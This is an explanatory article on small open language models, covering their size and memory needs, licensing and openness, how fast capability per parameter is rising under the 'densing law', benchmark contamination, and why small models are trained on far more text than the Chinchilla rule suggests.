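# Small open language models: capability per parameter, on-device use, and who controls and audits them

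## What is a small open model, and what does it mean to run one on a device?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. With suitable training, it can answer questions, write code or operate other software in the same way. Its behaviour comes from a long list of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, and people usually measure a model's size by how many it has. A small model has up to a few billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest Chinese open models. A model is open if its developer has put the parameters on the internet for anyone to download. A laptop or phone can run a small open model without using a company's server.

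These models matter commercially because they are cheap and private to run, since the user already owns the computer and the text need not leave it. They are also of technical interest because they show how much size a given ability needs. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), which announced a family of models with about 2 billion parameters, suggests that this varies a good deal between abilities. The company's 1.7-billion-parameter text model scored 73.0 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, against 48.8 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which is more than five times its size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the larger model led by 80.4 to 63.4. These figures come from Liquid AI itself, although the GPQA Diamond comparison does not favor its model.

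### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's Gemma 4 models has 262,000 entries, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The model puts the tokens so far through a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters to produce a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Using a finished model this way is called inference, and running a model on a device means doing inference on that device.

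Training sets the model's parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the token that really comes next gets a higher score. Liquid AI used 22 trillion tokens for LFM3 and drew the last 3.5 trillion from a more carefully chosen set. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, as KDnuggets' *Best Small Language Models on Hugging Face Right Now!* explains.

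Post-training makes the base model useful. Liquid AI first trained LFM3's text model on another 1.75 trillion tokens of examples, including chats, reasoning and calls to other software. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers often take their examples from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Many recent small models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them slower but usually better at hard problems.

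A user who downloads such a model gets the result of all this without needing the infrastructure that produced it. Inference on the device needs no network connection and has no per-token charge. Privacy, however, depends on the software around the model. Liquid AI built LFM3's text model to research topics on the web and send briefings over WhatsApp, and an assistant that does those things sends data off the device even if the model runs locally.

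### Why size decides where a model can run

Inference needs the parameters at hand in memory, so a model's size sets the least capable machine that can run it. To get the memory in bytes, multiply the number of parameters by the bits that each one takes, and divide by eight. For a model with 4 billion parameters:

- at 16 bits each, a common format for finished weights: 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 GB
- at 4 bits each: 4 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 GB

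Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB at 16 bits per weight and 2 GB at 4 bits. Many phones have only 8 GB of memory, and the operating system and apps need some of it, so only the 2 GB version can fit. GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open model with 744 billion parameters, takes almost 1,500 GB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for any phone or ordinary laptop.

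Published memory figures are close to the simple calculation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists 9.0 GB for the E4B model at 16 bits and 2.3 GB for the version quantised for phones. A text of 32,000 tokens adds 0.14 GB of working memory.

The name E4B also shows why a single parameter count can mislead. The E stands for "effective", and the model has 4.5 billion effective parameters out of 8 billion in total. Most of the difference lies in lookup tables, which a device can keep outside its fastest memory. A mixture of experts also complicates the count, because it splits much of the model into blocks and uses only some of them for any one token. The model in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) stores 24 billion parameters and uses 2 billion at a time. It therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as a small model, and Liquid AI reports 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max, a chip for expensive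 laptops. But the device still has to store all 24 billion parameters, which take up about 12 GB at 4 bits each, too much for most phones.

### Small is one thing, open another

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 68 models, sets the limit at 5 billion parameters, while KDnuggets sets it at 7 billion. About 10 billion is a reasonable upper limit now, since a model of that size takes up about 5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop. It also makes sense to include larger models whose designers reduced what the models store or use so that they fit on a device. The word "small" in a product's name is not a reliable guide. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 276 billion parameters, which is small only compared with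 its 975-billion-parameter sibling.

Whether a model is open doesn't depend on its size. Some open models are very large and nearly as capable as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. The autumn report from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, puts the gap at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Many models that run on devices are closed. Lu and colleagues note that Google and Samsung phones come with Gemini Nano, a Google model that other companies' apps can use, and that nearly every popular browser offers access to a small local model. Apple's built-in models are also closed.

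| Case | Example | Where inference happens | What an outsider can get at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed model behind an interface | Claude Fable 5 | The company's data centres | Replies only |
| Large open-weight model | GLM 5.2 | Any data centre or large server | The weights, given the hardware to load them |
| Small open-weight model | Gemma 4 E4B | The user's phone or laptop | The weights, on ordinary hardware |
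| Closed model built into a phone | Gemini Nano | The user's phone | Replies, through the phone's software |

The options in the last two rows give users much the same privacy and freedom from per-token fees, but they differ in who can inspect the model, alter it or refuse an update.

### Open weights, full openness and licences

Companies have called almost any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which defined the term for software, uses it more narrowly. Its *Open Source AI Definition* counts weights as open source only if the developer also releases the code and "data information" behind them. InfoQ (2024) summarises data information as enough detail about where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and processed it. Outsiders cannot repeat the training with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the training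 code or checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), auditors also struggle to find when and where a bias got in.

Few well-known models meet this test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Most of them are more accurately called open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights, whatever the developer has disclosed about the training. For example, Google published Gemma 4's weights and a detailed account of its design, but described the training data in little more than a sentence, as a mix of web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025.

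Some critics think even the official definition is too weak, because it requires only a description of the training data, not the data itself. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues that training data does the job in a neural network that source code does in ordinary software, so a definition that allows secret data "makes no sense" (Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*). In defence of its choice, the Open Source Initiative says that developers cannot legally or ethically share some data, and that anyone who wants a stricter standard is free to add one.

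"Fully open" is a stricter standard, which requires the developer to publish the training data and code as well as the weights. On 30 November 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), announced a family of five models that meets it. The release includes the models, their data and code, and 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. Pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so a university laboratory could realistically repeat the work, which it could not do for a model the size of GLM 5.2.

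A licence sets out what people may do with what a developer releases. Apache 2.0, originally a software licence, lets anyone use, change and share the weights, and sell products that contain them, without paying or asking. Anyone who redistributes the weights must include the licence and mark the files they changed. The permission is irrevocable for users who keep to the terms, so a developer can take down the download page but cannot recall existing copies. Some developers write their own licences. LFM3's LFM Open License has separate conditions for commercial use, according to TrustList's *LFM3-1.7B* (2026), and Meta requires people to accept its licence before downloading Llama 3.2. These licences don't determine how much a developer discloses. Gemma 4, for example, is released under Apache 2.0, but its training data is undisclosed.

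### From Mistral 7B to the models of late 2026

Researchers had small open models before there was much commercial use for them. Meta released versions of OPT with as few as 125 million parameters in 2022, and EleutherAI followed in 2023 with Pythia, a family of models for studying how models learn. Two other 2023 releases changed expectations. Microsoft's Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote code well for its size after training on text that resembled textbooks. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B under the Apache 2.0 license and reported that it beat a Meta model nearly twice as large. Lu and colleagues date the surge in small models from the end of that year. Google's Gemma, OpenBMB's MiniCPM, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Meta's Llama 3.2 all came out between February and September 2024 in versions with 3 billion parameters or fewer. In 2025 developers began to distil step-by-step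 reasoning from large models into small ones. One from DeepSeek has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

In 2026 Google reported that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matched Gemma 3 27B, its model from the year before, with a tenth of the parameters. That ratio counts only E2B's 2.3 billion effective parameters. With all 5 billion counted, it is nearer a fifth. E2B also reasons in writing before it answers, which the older model did not do. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, E2B still scored lower, with 60.0 against 67.6 for Gemma 3 27B.

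These are the main families at the start of December 2026:

- Gemma 4 (Google): E2B, E4B and 12B, with larger versions of 26 and 31 billion parameters; in public use by June 2026; Apache 2.0.
- Qwen3.5 small series (Alibaba): 0.8 to 9 billion; March 2026; Apache 2.0. The newer Qwen3.8-27B, from August, is too large to count as small.
- LFM3 (Liquid AI): six models of about 2 billion, for text, images, sound and decisions; 27 October 2026; LFM Open License.
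- MiniCPM (OpenBMB, a Chinese open-model group): MiniCPM5, with 2.5 billion, was current by October 2026. The licence has changed between generations.
- Granite (IBM): the latest small additions are specialists, the Granite Docling V2 models of 500 million and 2 billion for converting documents, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists at the start of December 2026; Apache 2.0.
- Phi (Microsoft): Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion; early 2025; the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0.
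- Olmicro (Ai2): 275 million to 2.7 billion; 30 November 2026; fully open, but base models only, so they need post-training before they can serve as assistants.
- SmolLM3 (Hugging Face): 3 billion; July 2025; Apache 2.0, with the training recipe and data mixture public.

Qwen has the largest following among developers, who have built more than 170,000 models on it, according to Hugging Face's autumn report. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all Hugging Face downloads to date and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to the company's summer figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). These figures overstate the demand for small assistants, because Hugging Face also hosts many small models that sort, search or label text but don't generate it. Even so, Qwen3-0.6B, which does generate text, had 19.1 million downloads when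 KDnuggets checked.

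## How fast is capability per parameter rising, and how is that measured?

Google compared Gemma 4 E2B with a much larger model from the year before. Such comparisons are a common way to present progress in small models, but one pair of models from one company is weak evidence of the general rate. The best-known estimate of that rate is the "densing law", which a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed in a 2024 preprint, with a later version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes “Densing Law”*, in about 3.5 months a model with half the parameters will match the best open models of today. Other evidence suggests slower progress, and the rate depends heavily on which ability a test measures.

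### Capability density, step by step

The law concerns capability density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's scores, divided by the given model's actual size. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Train a series of reference models of different sizes in the same way and test them.
2. Fit a curve from size to score. The Tsinghua group did this in two stages. The first predicts a model's loss on the test answers (the lower the probability it gives to the correct text, the higher the loss) from its parameters and training tokens. The second converts loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. Loss is useful here because it falls smoothly even among tiny models, whose scores barely rise above guessing.
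3. Take the score of the model under study and read back along the curves to the size of reference model that would earn it. This is the model's effective size.
4. Divide the effective size by the actual size.

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. MiniCPM-3-4B, a 2024 model, had a density of about 3, so it performed as well as a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model less than a tenth of its size would have matched it.

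The group then plotted density against release date and fitted a line through the highest values only:

ln(max density) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama, B sets the starting level and A is the growth rate. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, or 0.693. The preprint put A at about 0.007 per day, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. The journal version covers 51 open models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The group also reported that growth sped up after the release of ChatGPT. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, A rose from 0.0048 to 0.0073, shortening the doubling time from 144 days to 95.

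### Working the law forward

If capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of about 11 in a year. At that rate, if an 8-billion-parameter model reaches some score today, a model with about 0.75 billion parameters should reach it a year from now.

The law is easy to check on MMLU-Pro because dated scores exist for many small models. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 48, according to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Under the law, a model with 0.75 billion parameters should have matched that score by July 2025. Qwen3.5-0.8B came out more than seven months later, in March 2026, and still fell short. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, reports a score of 42.3 when the model reasons in writing before it answers and 29.7 when it does not. Under the law, 0.18 billion parameters should have been enough to score 48 by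 then.

The next larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 66.5 with reasoning and 55.3 without. Interpolating between the two models puts the size needed for a score of 48 at about 1 billion parameters with reasoning and 1.5 billion without. The required size therefore halved about every six months if the new model uses reasoning, and about every eight months if it doesn't. The table repeats this calculation from other starting points, using the scores with reasoning and the 79.1 that Qwen reports for the 4-billion-parameter version.

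| Starting model | MMLU-Pro score | Size the law implies for March 2026 | Size needed in practice | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 48 | 0.18 billion | about 1 billion | 6 months |
| Phi-4, 15 billion, December 2024 | 71 | 0.8 billion | about 2.5 billion | 6 months |
| Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 67 | 2.7 billion | about 2 billion | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, May 2025 | 74 | 1.3 billion | about 3 billion | 6 months |

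The Gemma row shows faster improvement than the law predicts, but the other rows are a fairer check. The law describes the models with the most capability per parameter at a given time, and Gemma 3 27B was not one of them, at least on this test, since Phi-4 had scored higher three months earlier with about half the parameters. The other rows suggest that the size needed for a given MMLU-Pro score falls by a factor of three or four a year, rather than the law's eleven.

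The rate is similar on GPQA Diamond, the science test. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 61 in May 2025, and Liquid AI's 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 scored 63.4 in October 2026. The parameter count for a score above 60 therefore fell about fivefold in 17 months, halving about every seven and a half months.

These are only a few comparisons, and some other model with under a billion parameters may have beaten Qwen's. On the other hand, most of Epoch AI's figures for the older models come from independent testers, while the Qwen3.5 and LFM3 scores come from their developers. Epoch AI notes that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher, so progress probably looks a little faster here than it was.

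### Objections to the law

Benjamin and Lawrence, who in 2026 rechecked a paper critical of the law, think the law is "very suspect" too. They object that the group calibrated density on tiny in-house models, did not control for obvious confounders and used statistical methods that inflate the significance of the result. They did not set out the case in full. If the reference models were bad for their size, every density would be too high by the same factor, which would change B but not the doubling time. An error in the shape of the curve would matter more. Newer models have larger effective sizes, so their densities depend on parts of the curve further from the small models that anchor it, and an error there would change A and so the doubling time.

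The Tsinghua group fitted the curve from loss to score on models with under 4 billion parameters, then used it to predict the scores of two models with tens of billions. The predictions were close, but this checks only the second stage. It also matters that members of the group build MiniCPM, which supplied data for the curve and has one of the highest densities.

Another objection is that the law is fitted only to the best models. A record can only rise, and as more developers release models, the chance that one of them gets a misleadingly high score rises too. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, dealt with this by estimating the score that 98% of comparable models fall below, which a single outlier can't move much. The maximum is still sensible to track, because people who want a model for their phone will pick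 one of the best, but it doesn't describe the typical small model.

Density also ignores how much data and computation developers use in training. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the whole law might come from developers training small models with ever more computation. The best evidence on this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used thousands of open models to estimate the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training computation, then checked whether later models beat it. That score hardly changed on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, but it clearly kept rising on hard competition mathematics.

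So on many tests, much of the gain in density probably comes from more training, not from better use of the same amount of training. This makes little difference to someone who downloads the model, because the developer has already paid for the training. But it affects the forecast, because spending per parameter cannot triple every year indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues also show how much the choice of test matters. They estimated that between 2022 and 2026 the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. (Small models in Epoch AI's list score well above 52%, probably because the procedure Zhang and colleagues used does not let a model reason before it picks an option.) Density would therefore have risen much more if calculated from the mathematics test than from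 MMLU-Pro. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found no rise in the recall of obscure facts per parameter.

Higher scores can also require more computation when the model runs. Qwen3.5-2B gains 11 points on MMLU-Pro by reasoning before it answers, but the user has to wait for the extra tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Qwen3.5-2B used nearly twice as many tokens as the 202 million used by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest setting. The Tsinghua group scored models without extended reasoning, and suggested that a future version of density should count the computation spent on an answer instead of parameters. Measures such as intelligence per watt, which compares accuracy with power use, account for the demands on the device.

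### Tests that models have already seen

All these figures rely on test scores reflecting ability. Two common problems can inflate the scores. One is contamination, where the test's questions and answers get into the training data and the model can recite them. The other is benchmark tuning, where the developer trains the model on material made to resemble the test, so its score rises more than its skill does.

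*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence of contamination. Four open base models received a few solved examples and a test question, and were allowed to keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test with their reference answers, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9%.

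The paper then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.7, which can't be a fair measure of its programming ability.

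HumanEval is one of the five tests behind the densing law. The Tsinghua group scored only base models, partly because post-training data may contain material similar to the tests, and it admitted that contamination remained unsolved. This precaution is much less useful when base models can recite whole tests. The experiment does not show how common the problem is in the main small families, because none of its four models belongs to them. But Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of inflated scores among 90 results from leading models on a 2025 mathematics competition.

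A test can also become less useful without any leak. Once most models score near the top, the S-shaped curve is almost flat, so a one-point gain, which may be noise, translates into a large jump in effective size. A perfect score corresponds to no effective size. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination makes this worse, because only the few questions that are still hard and have not leaked are then informative. The Tsinghua group agrees that the tests need to be replaced regularly, but each replacement makes new densities harder to compare with old ones.

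One way to avoid leaked questions is to test models on text written after they were trained. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 base models predict articles, fiction, scientific papers and code collected in July 2026. The higher the probability a model gives to the real next token, the fewer bits are needed to compress the text with it. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. Mistral 7B, from 2023, scored 7.02%, and Qwen3.5-4B, released about 29 months later, scored 6.98%. The model size needed for that level of prediction therefore fell by a factor of only 1.7, while the densing law implies a factor of about 300. Qwen3.5-0.8B did much worse, at 8.62%.

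The measured rate is faster when the starting model is weaker, as with Gemma. Llama 2 7B, also from 2023, scored 7.59, and the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV7-G1J nearly matched it with 7.64. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a similar score halves about every year and a half, which is still far slower than the law's rate.

Results by type of text help explain the difference. Qwen3.5-4B predicts Python code and mathematics papers better than Mistral 7B, but news and fiction worse. Developers seem to have improved small models most in the technical areas that popular tests cover. This need not be cheating, since many users want help in these areas. Prediction is also an incomplete measure of ability, because it rewards knowledge of names and events and leaves out everything that post-training adds. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that models that compress technical text better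 also tend to score higher on MMLU, though much of the link exists because larger models do better on both.

Private tests, whose questions the organisers keep secret, offer another check. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. They were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Tuning to public tests could explain the difference, but so could the fact that all the reasoning tests in the sample were private, or that organisers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. The comparison also covers open models of every size. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks, but it offers this as a caution about its own results and does not measure the effect.

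### How far behind is a model that runs at home?

Another way to measure progress, which needs no reference models, is to time how long the performance of the best model in the world takes to become available on a single gaming graphics card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that this took 6 to 12 months, using cards such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits in such a card's memory. At roughly 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 13.6 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB). Working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens adds 6.6 GiB and the supporting software about 2, which nearly fills the 24 GB card of the previous generation. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion parameters for that card and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. It then fitted one trend line through the best open models under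 the limit and another through the best models of any kind, and took the average distance between the two lines in months:

- GPQA Diamond: 7.4 months
- MMLU-Pro: 7.3 months
- Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests: 6.3 months
- LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers: 12.4 months

The lag is longest on LM Arena, which relies on people's preferences instead of fixed questions with known answers. That fits the warning about tuning, though Epoch AI points out that LM Arena has its own limitations. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card were also improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

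Epoch AI's list of findings up to October 2026 has no newer figure for gaming cards. Its more recent estimates cover open models of any size. Epoch AI put them four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026, and in October it put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Many of those models are far too large for a gaming card, so these estimates don't update the gaming-card figure.

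The August 2025 figure also does not apply to phones. The open models near the top of Epoch AI's list had about 30 billion parameters, while a phone needs a model with closer to 2 or 4 billion. Qwen3.5-4B scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro in March 2026. Closed models first passed that score in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, so the lag was about 15 months. Qwen3.5-2B scored 66.5, a lag of about two years, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had scored 70 in February 2024. Both estimates use the developer's own scores on a public test, and the lag in everyday use is probably longer.

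## Why are small models trained on so much more text than their size seems to need?

Training text per parameter has grown rapidly and now far exceeds the standard advice of 2022, which was about 20 tokens per parameter. Liquid AI trained LFM3-1.7B on about 13,000 tokens per parameter. By the 2022 standard, this is a poor use of a training budget, because the same computation could have produced a much larger model that predicts text better. Training the small model still makes sense because the larger one would cost more on every request and would not fit on a phone.

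### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

The advice comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a given C, doubling the model halves the text. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that a developer with more computation should increase both in equal proportion. By their estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion should get 205 billion.

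Large models of the time were far below this ratio. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. As a test, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

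The team also fitted a formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters. The last is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, and it is the only term that more text shrinks.

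These constants are famous and slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. It even implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. The fitting software had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding made the error worse. The corrected formula is

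loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it gives a ratio of about 20 again, in line with the original team's other two methods.

### Paying once for training and again for every use

The Chinchilla rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the fewest total operations, counting 6ND for training and 2N for every token of use, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

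Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model trained by the rule and expects the model to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same loss and saves 17% of the total computation. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters, trains on 2.84 times as much text, and saves 28%. Light use barely changes the best choice. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, it has 6 billion parameters and trains on 18% more text.

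That sum assumes that one party pays for everything. With an on-device model, the developer pays for training, while the user supplies the memory and electricity and waits for the output. The device's memory also limits N. Once N reaches that limit, the developer's main remaining option before post-training is to use more or better text.

Developers have far exceeded the ratios in these examples. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M-Base* lists 28 trillion training tokens for a 230-million-parameter model. A third-party copy of a model card, *unsloth/Qwen3-1.7B-Base* (2025), lists 36 trillion for one of Alibaba's small models.

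| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | 13,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 28 trillion | 122,000 |

### What LFM3 gave up, and what it gained

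The formula gives a rough idea of the trade for LFM3-1.7B.

1. Training compute, a quantity that some AI laws use as a threshold, was 6 × 1.7 billion × 22 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^23 operations.
2. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². The same computation would therefore train a model with 43 billion parameters on about 0.86 trillion tokens.
3. With the published constants, the predicted loss is 1.690 + 0.296 + 0.075 = 2.06 for the small model and 1.690 + 0.098 + 0.187 = 1.98 for the large one.
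4. Each token of use takes 3.4 billion operations with the small model and 86 billion with the large one, a factor of 25. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 0.9 GB and 22 GB.

The small model typically gives the right token a probability of 12.7%, and the large one 13.9%. The corrected constants widen the gap, with a loss of 2.14 for the small model and 2.00 for the large one. With either set of constants, the small model is somewhat worse but takes 1/25 as much compute to run.

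The separate terms also show that most of the small model's avoidable loss comes from its size, and more text cannot reduce that part. Even with infinite training text, its predicted loss would be 1.99, still slightly above that of the larger model. Each doubling of the text also helps less. Doubling from 1 to 2 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.03, while doubling from 22 to 44 trillion lowers it by 0.013.

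Under the corrected constants, a model trained by the rule would match LFM3's predicted loss with about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, using less than a twentieth of LFM3's training computation. But LFM3 uses about 15 billion fewer operations per token when it runs, so it makes up for its extra training computation after some 14 trillion tokens of use, or 1.4 million tokens for each of ten million users. The published constants put this break-even point nearer 6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is rough.

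These predictions extrapolate the formula far beyond its data. Liquid AI trained LFM3 on 44 times as many tokens as the longest of the 2022 runs used, and few of those runs used more than 100 tokens per parameter. The company also used different text and a different design, so the predictions apply to a conventional model of LFM3's size, and LFM3's real loss will differ.

Sardana and colleagues tested part of this range by training 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones on no more than 1,000. Loss kept falling and scores on ordinary tests kept rising as the amount of text grew. But curves fitted only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much more text would help. With the constants fitted to all the runs, the predicted losses in the LFM3 example are about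 2.27 and 2.05. These levels can't be compared with the earlier ones because the training text was different, but the gap is wider again, so LFM3 probably gave up more than the 2022 formula suggests.

The case for small models is stronger when they can make several attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models using fixed amounts of computation for training and for answering, so a model with 37 million parameters got about 27 attempts and one with 901 million got about one. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On a set of simple reasoning problems, the best small model solved 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the best model trained by the 2022 rule. This advantage is useful only where there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a test suite for code. All the models had under a billion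 parameters, and on some real question sets both kinds scored below 2%.

### Better text as well as more of it

The formula also treats every token as equally useful. Microsoft's Phi-1 did well in 2023 with only about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5, which raised hopes that quality could replace quantity. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite evidence that better text lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters. In practice, developers of small models now select text carefully and still train on enormous amounts of it.

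The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes such a recipe for a model with 300 million parameters. After removing duplicates, the team rewrote tables, lists and question-and-answer pages so that their meaning was easier to learn. It had leading models add intermediate steps and explanatory comments to some of the mathematics and code. The team then labelled each document by subject, quality, density of knowledge, difficulty and style, and chose a mixture of these types for each stage of training:

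- 3 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0003 (the learning rate controls how far each step changes the weights)
- 800 billion tokens at 0.0001
- 200 billion tokens at a rate that started at 0.00004 and then fell
- 100 billion tokens on the same schedule, in passages of up to 32,000 tokens

To find good data mixtures with little compute, the team made short trial runs from the same checkpoint and blended the resulting weight changes to estimate roughly how untried mixtures would perform. It then trained on the best candidates directly. Pre-training took about ten weeks on 32 graphics processors. The team considers data and scheduling "much more" important at this size than extra tokens, although it still used about 14,000 tokens per parameter.

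Liquid AI's own models offer some support for that view. *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base* lists 2.69 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens, so LFM3-1.7B used about 40% as much training computation. Yet LFM3 averages 49.4 on the company's set of tests, against 31.5 for the post-trained version of the older model. For LFM3, Liquid AI added scientific papers, code from whole repositories and much more mathematics to the training text. It also changed the architecture and the post-training, so the comparison can't show how much the text contributed.

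### Spending a small number of parameters well

A developer can put a fixed number of parameters into more layers or into wider ones. A layer is one round of the model's calculation, and its width is how many numbers represent each token. In 2024 Meta's MobileLLM project found that deep, narrow models outperformed shallow, wide ones below a billion parameters. The MNN team compared 16, 28 and 36 layers at about 300 million parameters. Going from 16 to 28 layers lowered the training loss substantially and raised test scores. Using 36 layers did not raise scores further and slowed the model from 355 to 323 tokens a second on an iPad Pro, so the team chose 28.

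Adding layers slows a model down because each layer needs the output of the one before. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller model can respond more slowly than a larger one, and adds a term for the model's shape to the Chinchilla formula.

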